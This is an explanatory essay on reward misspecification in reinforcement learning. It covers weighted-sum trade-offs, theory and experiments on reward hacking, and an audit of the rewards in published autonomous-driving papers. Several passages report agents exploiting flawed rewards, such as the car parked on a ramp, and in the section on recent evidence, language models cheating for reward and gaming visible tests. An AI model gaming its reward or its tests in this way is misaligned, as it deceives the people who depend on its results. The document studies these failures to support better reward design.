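The moderate car is never the best of the three, because it beats the careful car only for weights below 40 and the fast car only for weights above 80. If it made 120 units of progress instead of 110, it would be the best for any weight between 40 and 80. Choosing between the careful and fast cars by coin toss averages 115 units of progress with 0.25 collisions. On a plot of progress against collisions, 110 units puts the moderate car below the line joining the other two, and it would have to be above that line to be the best for any weight.

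Someone who cares about the risk on each drive may well prefer the moderate car, even though the coin-tossing agent gets further and collides no more often on average. Half of that agent's passengers ride in a car that averages a collision every two drives. A weighted sum of averages can't express a preference for less risk on each drive. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that if policies may involve chance, weighted sums can find every policy that no other policy beats on all the terms at once, but the moderate car isn't one of those. The weights can't pick out a particular mixture either. At a weight of 60, the careful car, the fast car and every mixture of them tie, and at any other weight one of the two cars wins.

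*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey, notes that a linear sum is appropriate when people can buy and sell each objective on an open market. This condition fits repair bills better than injuries. Nonlinear rules can reach some of the compromises that linear sums miss, but they can also fail. In a small example in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), neither linear weights nor a rule that sets a threshold for one objective and then minimises time finds the desired policy. On average, the threshold rule's policy is worse than the desired one on at least one objective and better on neither.

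### Training that helps and then harms

Training passes through intermediate policies before it reaches an extreme trade-off between the terms, and the true return can rise during one part of training and fall during the next. Suppose a collision should carry a penalty of 80 points, but the designers set it at 50. An untrained car makes 20 units of progress with 0.4 collisions per drive, and training first makes it more careful and then makes it faster.

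| Stage of training | Specified return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | −12 |
| Careful | 100 | 100 |
| Fast | 105 | 90 |

Anyone who tested the car in the middle of training would have had good reason to trust the reward.

Karwowski and colleagues explain why this pattern is common. They treat each reward as a direction in the space of behaviours, where the achievable behaviours form a shape with flat sides. If the specified and true directions are less than 90 degrees apart, and training starts from a policy inside the shape, the true return rises at first. When training reaches a flat side, it has to turn and slide along it, and this turn, like each later one, may lead away from the true goal.

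They measured how often this happens in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. In 19.3% of cases, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the specified reward harder. People don't write rewards at random, so this figure doesn't measure how often the true return will drop in real projects.

One rule for when to stop training requires an upper limit on the angle between the specified reward and the true one. Training ends once further changes in behaviour add so little specified reward that some true reward within that angle could be falling. The rule prevented the drop every time, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. A designer who doesn't know the true reward will also struggle to estimate how far the specified one is from it.

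### What happens to a term left out

The collision penalty in that example was too low. Leaving a term out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which such an omission must lead to a bad outcome.

In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but increasing any of them uses up a shared, limited resource. The agent changes the world step by step towards the highest specified reward it can reach.

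Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. Suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement, none of the attributes can fall below 0, and the system starts out with plenty of diversity and well-being:

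| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Specified reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early exchanges of diversity for revenue benefit everyone, because revenue starts out scarce and giving up a little diversity raises it a lot. In later exchanges, the lost diversity is worth more than the added revenue, but the agent makes them anyway because its reward gives diversity no weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the reward leaves out ends at its minimum.

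That may be tolerable if the minimum isn't too bad, as in the table. Their main theorem covers the worse case. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for every reward that leaves something out and any level of true value, however low, the agent eventually drives the true value below that level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition holds, for example, when people value each further unit of an attribute less, or when each further unit uses up more of the resource, until the next unit is hardly worth having. (The exact statement also asks that value and cost add up separately across attributes.)

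The theorem's assumptions don't fit every omission. It assumes that the attributes always compete, but in driving, a fuel penalty discourages harsh acceleration and so gives passengers some comfort even without a comfort term. It also assumes that the agent gets as close as possible to the maximum specified reward, and many trained agents stop well short. Finally, it assumes that the reward stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the true value can keep improving if people can revise the reward often enough, the reward always includes the attributes that currently matter most, and the agent wastes no resources.

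### Rewards that can never conflict

Skalse and colleagues proved that a designer can almost never write an imperfect reward that is safe to maximise when policies may randomise freely. The collision example shows why. With a specified weight of 50 and a true weight of 80, any change in driving that gains 65 units of progress per extra collision raises the specified return and lowers the true one. Any difference between the two weights leaves room for such a change, and an agent that can adjust the probability of every action slightly in any direction can nearly always find one.

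The result still holds if we consider only policies whose specified return is within some small distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic but explore occasionally.

The outlook improves if the agent has only a finite number of policies available. With a true collision weight of 100, the careful car, the fast car and the better moderate car (the one that makes 120 units of progress) score 100, 80 and 95. With a specified weight of 80, they score 100, 90 and 100. The specified reward gives the careful and moderate cars the same score, but it never ranks a worse car above a better one. Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect but safe reward like this exists for every finite set of policies.

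*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction. The proof fails if all the policies lie on one straight line, as they do when the careful car and the fast car are the only two. A weighted sum can only rise, fall or stay level along the whole line, so any two rewards that don't stay level must rank the policies in either the same order or exactly the opposite order.

The same paper also covers agents trained with the right reward in an inaccurate simulator. Here too, the simulator can rank two policies in the opposite order from reality, and the paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. Simulators are worse than rewards in one respect, because limiting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe imperfect simulator exists.

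Whether training actually finds the bad exchange is a question for experiments.

### What stronger agents did with nine flawed rewards

The best-known experiment is by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They took four simulated tasks, wrote a true reward for each, and then trained agents on nine deliberately flawed versions, which they call proxies:

| Task | Flaw in the specified reward | Did the true reward drop in larger models? |
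|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of travel time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic policy | Weight on health too small | No |
| Pandemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Weight on smooth movement too small | No |
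| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes, gradually |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural networks that controlled the agents. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Agents with larger networks generally earned more specified reward and less true reward.

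In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward counts travel time, and the flawed one counts average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks instead parked the car on the ramp, which kept the average speed higher but meant that its passengers never arrived. In an invented example with 20 cars, if 19 drive at 30 metres per second and the twentieth stands still, the average is 28.5. If the twentieth merges at 20 and slows the others to 28, the average is 27.6.

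In the pandemic task, the agent decides each day whether to tighten or loosen social distancing rules. Agents with larger networks tightened the rules earlier. This kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low, but it imposed strict rules before the public could see a reason for them, and the reward had no term for the political damage from doing so.

The drops were sudden. At some network size, the specified reward rose sharply, the true reward fell sharply, and the agent's behavior changed qualitatively. The geometry suggests an explanation, though Pan and colleagues don't test it. A larger network can learn policies that a smaller one can't, which adds new corners to the shape. If one of these corners has a higher specified return than any earlier one, the agent moves there, however far away it is. A threshold in the weights can't explain the jump, because the weights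 were fixed.

Larger networks aren't always more capable, so Pan and colleagues tried other ways of making agents stronger. Traffic agents that could control their acceleration more finely earned about the same specified reward but less true reward. Pandemic agents with better data on infections earned slightly less true reward. When the Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks had not lowered the true reward, but with longer training it rose at first and then fell.

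Four of the nine flaws were wrong weights, and only one of those led to a drop in true reward in larger models. This is what we would expect if a wrong weight matters only when it falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The penalty for shooting in Riverraid also did little harm. The agent was rewarded for staying alive as well as penalized for shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. More capable agents shot less but survived longer, and earned points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

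Whether the agent fails the insulin task depends on whether health or cost is the true reward. Larger networks kept patients healthier but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's costs as the true reward, so they counted this as a failure. Later work uses the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the flawed one.

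Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted network. Every detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. Plotting a trend doesn't give much warning either, because the true reward may show no problem until just before it drops.

### When a good correlation breaks

Pan and colleagues found that the specified and true rewards rose and fell together in nearly all their tasks, even among the trained agents, so most of the flawed rewards were not simply bad measures. The exception was average speed in the merging task.

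Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this observation. People choose a measure because it correlates with what they want in familiar behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journeys. The definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as a model of human driving, and calls the specified reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is easier to apply than that of Skalse and colleagues because it sets a clear threshold for failure and doesn't classify nearly every reward as hackable.

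It also gives a guarantee. Measure the gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward, and write D for how far the new policy strays into situations that are rare under the base policy. (D is the square root of a quantity called the chi-squared divergence.) Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − D√(1 − r²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If D is 1.2, the true gain is at least 0.35. If D is 2, the lower bound is −0.25, so an improvement isn't guaranteed. A large proxy gain is reassuring only if the agent earned it in situations the base policy commonly visits. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that enter situations the base policy never visits.

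Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a training method that subtracts a penalty for D. They tested it on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. The table gives the true reward in the first four, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy only | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
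| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone performed worse than the base policy every time, which confirms Pan and colleagues' traffic and pandemic results in separate experiments. Adding the penalty prevented this, but in the pandemic task it produced only a small part of the possible improvement, probably because the best policies are very different from the base policy.

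Companies that train language models usually penalise differences from the base policy in individual choices. In the insulin task, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by that measure, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Small differences add up over a long episode, so Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the situations the agent reaches with those the base policy reaches.

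Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the earlier method used the true reward to choose its settings, which a real designer can't do. They train the agent against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. One version assumes that the designers know the right terms and are unsure only about the weights. This version performed best under the worst-case weights on those terms. Its performance fell when the evaluation included a term absent from training, while the more general version's performance barely fell.

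Their pandemic reward shows how much one omission can matter. The proxy gives infections a weight of 10, the level of restrictions 0.1 and smooth changes in policy 0.01. The true reward also includes political cost, with a weight of 10, so the proxy omits a term that weighs as much as infections while including one that weighs only 0.01.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the same set of tasks in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They think many failures arise because people misjudge how small rewards add up over an episode. This suggests that the reward may be wrong in only a few situations, and that correcting it there can be enough.

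### Recent evidence from language models

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tests fairly directly whether an agent pursues the reward that is easiest to earn. Its language models could earn reward by solving problems or by cheating. Some solved problems honestly for a while, then returned to cheating. With easier problems, one of the two models, Phi-4-mini-instruct, kept solving them honestly. The other, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, still got fewer answers right and went back to cheating. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could count towards each training update, which reduced the reward available from honest solving but left the reward for cheating unchanged. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

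It is less clear whether stronger models cheat more. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, much as in Pan and colleagues' traffic task. The paper's measure of hacking was 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter one. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on long tasks, found the opposite trend. Nearly all its agents did well on the tests they could see, but stronger agents did better on hidden tests of the same requirements, so the gap between the two scores shrank with capability, though it never reached zero. Part of that gap may reflect weaker programming, since a model can fail a hidden test without having gamed the visible one.

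These findings are compatible because greater capability makes both exploits and legitimate solutions easier to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the task. The car on the ramp had no legitimate way to match the average speed it got by parking, whereas a strong programmer can often pass the visible tests by writing a correct program.

The timing is also hard to predict. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small language model against written criteria with known flaws. In the runs where hacking took hold, the specified reward kept rising while a clean version of the reward levelled off or fell, but when this began varied widely. Some of the affected models still scored almost as well as before on a general test of chat quality, possibly because the judge in that test rewarded the same tricks.

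### If the terms and weights are right

Strong optimisation is not a problem in itself. If every term is a true outcome and every weight is correct, the specified return is the true return, and a stronger agent can only do better by it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept this for a complete objective. The jump at 60 is then harmless too, because if a collision really is as bad as losing 60 units of progress, the careful and fast cars are equally good.

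Small errors in the weights needn't be serious either. Suppose a collision truly costs 65 and the designers set the penalty at 55. The agent drives fast, for a true return of 97.5, when it could have had 100. In general, write w* for the true weights and μ* for the term totals of the truly best policy. The loss is at most

(w₁* − w₁)(μ₁* − μ₁) + … + (wₙ* − wₙ)(μₙ* − μₙ)

because the agent's policy scores at least as well as the truly best one under the specified weights. In the example this comes to 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the actual loss is 2.5. An error in a weight is expensive only if the agent can change that term a lot. Stronger agents can usually change more, so they need more accurate weights. For a missing term, the error is its entire true weight.

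The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues support the reply. In all four tasks in the table, agents trained on the true reward did far better than agents trained on the proxy, even though no penalty constrained them. But the researchers had written the true reward for those tasks themselves, so it was correct by definition. For the language model, they used a large reward model trained on human preferences as a stand-in for the true reward. They didn't train an agent on it for comparison because they had found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

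## Checking a reward on paper: the audit of nineteen driving papers

Anyone can add up what each behaviour would earn under a published reward function without training an agent. Knox and colleagues turned this kind of arithmetic into eight checks and applied them to driving. Their audit appeared as a preprint in 2021 and as a journal article in 2023.

The audit covered 19 papers. Thirteen were all the papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that the researchers could find at top robotics and machine-learning venues, and the other six came from respected venues that focus on driving. The researchers then picked ten of the 19, arbitrarily by their own account, to study in detail.

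Calculating a drive's return requires the reward formula, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers, the one on CIRL, gave all four. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors, and some details were still missing. The overtaking paper's first author, for instance, no longer had access to the length of the route.

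In the journal article, failing any of the first five checks counts as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last three counts as a warning. In the preprint, a missing outcome also counted as a warning.

### Hints mixed in with outcomes

The first check is for unsafe shaping. The auditor checks whether each term measures an outcome or is a hint about how to drive. A reward that includes hints fails unless they follow a known safe method, such as the potential-based form, or there is at least a persuasive argument that they do no harm.

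Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, four clearly didn't, and two were debatable. The clear cases of shaping include a penalty for having the turn signal on and a penalty for steering in any direction but straight ahead. One of the debatable rewards penalizes distance from the middle of the lane, but its agent is a low-level controller and another program chooses the lane, so keeping to the lane is arguably the agent's whole task.

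Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied in detail. None of the eight separated its hints from its true reward, and none discussed a guarantee. Two acknowledged that they were shaping the reward. Only one of those two, a 2018 paper by Jaritz and colleagues on a racing game, discussed a drawback. Its cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

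Only three of the eight papers reported the return their agents earned. The rest relied on other measures of performance. If a car collides often and the paper doesn't give its return, a reader can't tell whether training failed to produce a high return or whether the reward made colliding worthwhile.

Hints have remained popular with driving researchers. In 2025, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* listed heading alignment and smooth steering among the commonly used reward terms.

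### A crash against a parked car

To check preference orderings, the auditor picks two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way and computes the return of each. The reward fails the check if it gives the worse trajectory the higher return. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward.

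The audit compared a car that never leaves its parking space, which anyone would prefer, with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination.

The reward in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) shows how the calculation works. The simulated car had to enter a busy roundabout and take the third exit. Every tenth of a second, the reward adds the smaller of v and 10 − v, where v is the speed in metres per second, and subtracts 0.1. It also subtracts 10 for a collision, 1 for leaving the lane, and a steering penalty that is zero when the car is going straight.

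The speed term is highest at 5 metres per second. The audit assumes a route of 125 metres, which takes 25 seconds at that speed, or half the time limit. A car that crashes halfway has driven for 125 steps and earns

125 × 5 − 125 × 0.1 − 10 − 1 = 601.5

A parked car loses 0.1 on each of the 500 steps before time runs out, for a return of −50. The crash therefore scores more than 650 points higher. The collision penalty equals the reward for two steps, or a fifth of a second, of driving at the best speed. It would have to exceed 661.5 for the crash to score lower than the parked car.

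This comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards. The tenth comes from the highway task of Huegle and colleagues, where collisions seem to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. The two that passed were the reward for *LeTS-Drive* (2019), a system for driving through crowds of pedestrians, and the intersection reward in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Isele, Rahimi and colleagues. The table also includes a system by Wang and colleagues (2020) that chooses high-level manoeuvres and leaves the steering to a motion planner.

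| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaritz and colleagues (racing game) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Min, Kim and Huh | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| *Implicit Affordances* | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Wang and colleagues | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
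| *LeTS-Drive* | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Knox and colleagues didn't do the calculations for the nine papers outside the detailed group, but from reading their rewards they expected a similar share to fail. They also note that road safety is the wrong standard for a racing game. If the racing game is excluded, six of eight papers fail.

The two rewards that pass are also the only two in the detailed group without hints. That may be partly coincidence, because the table shows a more direct cause. All seven failing rewards add points throughout the drive, for speed, progress or distance from other cars, so half a trip is worth hundreds or thousands of points. None of them subtracts more than 100 for the collision itself. The two passing rewards add nothing along the way, so an agent that crashes has earned no points to offset the penalty.

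The unit of damage in the CARLA reward is unclear, but this doesn't affect the result. Even with the unit that makes the penalty largest, a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 60 km/h loses about 50 points, so the crash still scores about 450 points more than the parked car.

### The risk that a correct ranking can hide

A reward can rank all three drives correctly and still be reckless. In his lecture, Knox gives the example of a reward with returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The order is right. But a car that arrives on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of

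0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

which is better than staying parked. Few people would send out a car that crashes on every tenth trip.

The third check therefore looks for the indifference point, the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

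The auditor then compares p with the crash risk that people accept. If the reward favours driving at a much higher risk, it fails the audit.

Isele and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. The audit assumes that a crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps, and that a parked car waits out the limit of 100 steps. Arriving then earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, crashing halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and staying parked earns −1. So

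p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Under this reward, driving is better than staying put as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six.

To compare this with human drivers, the audit converts p into distance. At the indifference point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for each crash, plus the half trip on which it crashes. With a crossing of six lane widths, or 0.02 km,

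(0.835/0.165 + 0.5) × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per collision

*LeTS-Drive* has a stricter reward. It subtracts 0.1 for each tenth of a second, 0.1 for each step on which the car speeds up or slows down, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second. The audit assumes a path of 40 metres and uses the system's average time of 29.6 seconds, which gives a speed of 1.35 metres per second. A car that crashes halfway then loses 15.7 points for the half trip and 2,326 for the crash, for a total of about −2,342.

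Both versions of the audit print −515.71 for this return. That number leaves out the v² and charges only 1,000 × 0.5 for the collision. The slip must have happened in writing up, because the published indifference point of 0.9617 and distance of 1.02 km per collision follow from −2,342. The printed return would give 0.82 and 0.2 km. (The returns for Min, Kim and Huh are also slightly off. The stated inputs give 667 and 1,354, which changes nothing.)

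The audit took its human crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). American drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. Knox and colleagues divided this distance by 37, an estimate of how much being over the legal alcohol limit multiplies the risk, to get about 3,000 km per crash for a drunk teenager.

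None of the nine rewards required the car to be safer than that before driving became the better choice. The seven that failed the parked-car comparison score even a certain crash halfway above staying put. The audit makes two mistakes, but correcting them doesn't make the rewards look any better. It reports that the strictest reward, *LeTS-Drive*, favors driving even when the car crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, but the audit's own inputs put the figure closer to 3,000. It also names drivers in their fifties as the safest group, while the AAA Foundation's data show that drivers in their sixties crash less often.

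### Loopholes and missing outcomes

The fourth check, for learnable loopholes, can't be done on paper alone. Someone has to train an agent, notice a pattern of bad behaviour, and work out whether the reward encourages it. The audit's only example is the racing car that stayed in the middle of the track, and it found nothing as spectacular as the bicycle that rode in circles. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had already found the worst loopholes and removed them by tuning the reward before publishing. If so, passing this check is weak evidence of how the reward would work with a stronger agent or on a different road.

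The fifth check compares a reward's terms with a list of everything the reward should measure. For driving, the audit used its own list of eight kinds of outcome: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger experience and effects on the world outside. All ten rewards lacked at least one. They most often covered time, collisions and progress, and Isele and colleagues' reward consists of almost exactly those three.

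This is the most subjective of the five, partly because one term can stand in for another. *LeTS-Drive* penalizes both acceleration and time, which together might roughly account for fuel use. Its acceleration penalty might also count as a partial measure of passenger experience.

The list also suits some tasks better than others. A reward for a whole taxi service should presumably include fuel, but fuel hardly matters over a 20-metre crossing. Isele and colleagues' reward fails because it leaves things out, yet it passes the parked-car comparison, which rewards with more terms fail. Adding the missing terms would improve it only if their weights were about right.

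### Three warnings

The last three checks look for signs that a reward needs closer study. One sign is redundant terms, such as overlapping penalties for collisions and repairs. The audit doesn't count how many of the published rewards have them. *Implicit Affordances* is a possible case, since it penalizes the car both for being away from the planned path and for pointing away from it. Any overlap was deliberate, because the designers added the second penalty to stop the car from wobbling.

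Trial-and-error reward design is another. The auditor asks how the designers chose their terms and weights, and suspects trial and error if the paper doesn't explain. Eight of the ten teams answered, and all eight had used trial and error.

Knox and colleagues object to this in principle, because the reward defines the problem and nobody should adjust a problem to suit one candidate solution. They also expect practical harm. A reward tuned with one learning algorithm may favour that algorithm in comparisons with others. Designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so the final agent may find behaviour that never appeared during tuning. Booth, Knox and colleagues later tested some of these suspicions in experiments.

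They accept trial and error in two situations. Designers can use it to tune hints if they keep the hints separate from the true reward, since hints are part of the solution. Designers may also learn something about what they want by watching an agent, in which case they should change the reward to match.

The last warning sign is an incomplete description of the problem, which nine of the ten papers had. Knox and colleagues conjecture that papers with missing details also tend to have worse rewards, because writing everything down makes designers think about it. Ten papers are too few to settle this, and the one with a full description, on CIRL, has a reward that gives crashing halfway 16,900 more points than staying parked.

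### Changing the assumptions

Knox and colleagues had to guess at a good deal in the audit, including most of the route lengths, and they invite readers to try other assumptions. They expect the qualitative results to hold under those assumptions, and the results mostly do.

Route length makes little difference to the roundabout reward, because a car that crashed as soon as it set off would score −11, while the parked car scores −50. The audit assumed 30 frames per second for Min, Kim and Huh's reward, but crashing would score lower than staying parked only if the simulator produced fewer than about one frame every three seconds.

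Distances per collision are more sensitive because they grow in proportion to the assumed route length. If the intersection were twice as wide and took just as long to cross, 0.11 km would become 0.22 km. The *LeTS-Drive* figure also depends on impact speed, rising from 1.02 to 4.3 km at 3 metres per second. It would match the drunk teenager's 3,000 km only if the car hit someone at about 290 km/h.

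The audit also ignores discounting, although nearly all the agents were trained with it. In his lecture, Knox defends this choice for tasks that end, because people don't judge a trip by exponentially shrinking the value of its later minutes and because undiscounted totals are easier to read. He would let the learning algorithm use a discount factor as a technical setting but leave it out of the definition of the task.

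Including discounting doesn't fix the rewards. At Chen and colleagues' factor of 0.99 per decision, the crash earns about 520 and the parked car −29. If Isele and colleagues' factor applies at every step, their indifference point moves from 0.835 to 0.87. Discounting makes the result for CIRL worse. Its factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second reduces a reward to a tenth of its value within 2.2 seconds, so a crash 30 seconds ahead has almost no effect. Measured from the start, the drive that crashes and the drive that arrives both earn 600.

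The reward for staying parked matters more. For Min, Kim and Huh, the audit assumes that the car can decline to set off and receive 0. For *LeTS-Drive* and the intersection reward, the parked car stays in the simulator and loses points until time runs out. A longer time limit increases that loss, so the same formula favors driving at a higher risk of crashing. With the 60-second limit that Isele and colleagues used in another experiment, the parked car loses 3 points instead of 1, and the indifference point falls to 0.65.

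The reward in *LeTS-Drive* has only penalties, and even a perfect trip returns −31.4. If the car could stay parked for a return of 0, that would score higher than any trip, so there would be no indifference point.

Wang and colleagues' reward is the clearest exception to the expectation that nothing much changes. It penalizes the difference between the car's actual speed and a desired speed, and the audit assumes that the desired speed of the parked car stays at 60 km/h for six minutes. That costs about 6,000 points. But the agent sets the desired speed itself, by raising or lowering it a certain percentage at a time. If it brought the desired speed close to zero, the parked car would escape that penalty and keep collecting 7.5 points a second for its distance from other vehicles. The reward also subtracts 1 point a second from a car that isn't moving and 50 when time runs out, so over 360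 seconds the total comes to roughly

360 × (7.5 − 1) − 50 = 2,290

Staying parked would then beat the crash, so the reward would pass the audit's comparison. But staying parked would also beat arriving, which earns 549.6. The reward looks flawed either way, and comparing only the crash with the parked car would miss this second flaw, so it seems wise to check how the reward ranks all three drives.

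### Simulated crossings and real roads

Comparing these rewards with teenage drivers is unfair in some ways. The human rates cover driving in general, including long stretches of empty road, while Isele and colleagues' car drives only the 20 metres where a crash is most likely. The AAA Foundation also counts only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator records every crash.

The comparison can also be made per crossing. The intersection reward favours driving as long as the agent crashes less than once in six crossings, but a human driver who crashed once in six crossings would soon lose their licence.

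A fairer complaint is that an indifference point doesn't predict how the trained agent will drive. Isele and colleagues tested one of their agents 10,000 times in each of four ordinary intersection tasks. It crashed seven times in those 40,000 runs, about a thousandth of the crash rate at its reward's indifference point.

The reason is that the indifference point compares driving with not driving at all, but an agent at a junction is mostly choosing between going now and going a little later. The agent loses 0.05 points by waiting one more second and about 11 by crashing, including the point it would have earned for arriving. So waiting is worthwhile whenever another second lowers the chance of a crash by more than about 1 in 220. In light traffic a safe gap soon appears, so the agent loses very little by waiting for it.

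In heavy traffic, waiting takes longer, and the effect of the reward's tolerance for crashes becomes visible. In a second experiment, Isele and colleagues doubled the traffic, blocked part of the car's view with obstacles and prevented the other cars from braking. They compared their agents with a rule-based driver that waits until no visible car is too close in time. With the shortest obstacles, their best agent crossed successfully on 92.8% of attempts, in 11.7 seconds on average, and crashed on 7.1%. The rule-based driver never crashed, but it took 28.6 seconds on average and ran out of time on 15.9% of attempts.

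Isele and colleagues didn't report returns for this test, but their figures are enough to estimate them, assuming that a crash takes about as long as a successful crossing:

agent: 0.928 × (1 − 0.585) + 0.071 × (−10.585) + 0.001 × (−3) ≈ −0.37

rule-based driver: 0.841 × (1 − 1.43) + 0.159 × (−3) ≈ −0.84

The car that crashed on one attempt in 14 scores better than the car that never crashed. The same holds for the medium and long obstacles. Real drivers would brake, so the crash rates are probably too high for a real street, but the ranking comes from the reward. The ranking seems to be better evidence against the reward than the comparison with teenagers, because the researchers tested both ways of driving.

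### Would a larger penalty keep the car parked?

The audit discusses an objection to the obvious fix, which is to raise the collision penalty. An agent crashes often early in training, so if the penalty is very large, staying still may in fact be better than driving with its current policy. The agent then learns not to move and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

The intersection task shows that this worry is serious. For driving and staying parked to be equally good at one crash per 3,000 km (150,000 crossings), the crash penalty would have to be about 270,000 instead of 10. The agent that crashed seven times in 40,000 runs would then lose about 47 points per crossing on average, while a parked car would lose 1. Even this skilled agent would do better to stay parked, and a beginner would have almost no reason to try driving.

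Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use properly designed hints. They also argue that a lenient penalty solves the problem only for a while. Whether a penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent drives at the time, so the right amount of leniency changes as the agent learns. The true reward describes the task, so it should stay the same. They therefore suggest raising the collision weight gradually during training, towards a true value fixed in advance.

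In the intersection example, the skilled agent earns more reward by driving than by staying parked as long as the crash penalty is below about 10,000. The designers could raise the penalty to near that level, then raise it further only as crashes became rarer. If the agent never became safe enough for the full penalty, it would end up parked, which is what most people would want from a car that can't drive safely.

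The reply is convincing about what the final reward should be, but the audit doesn't demonstrate that an agent can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks. It lists that as a task for future research.

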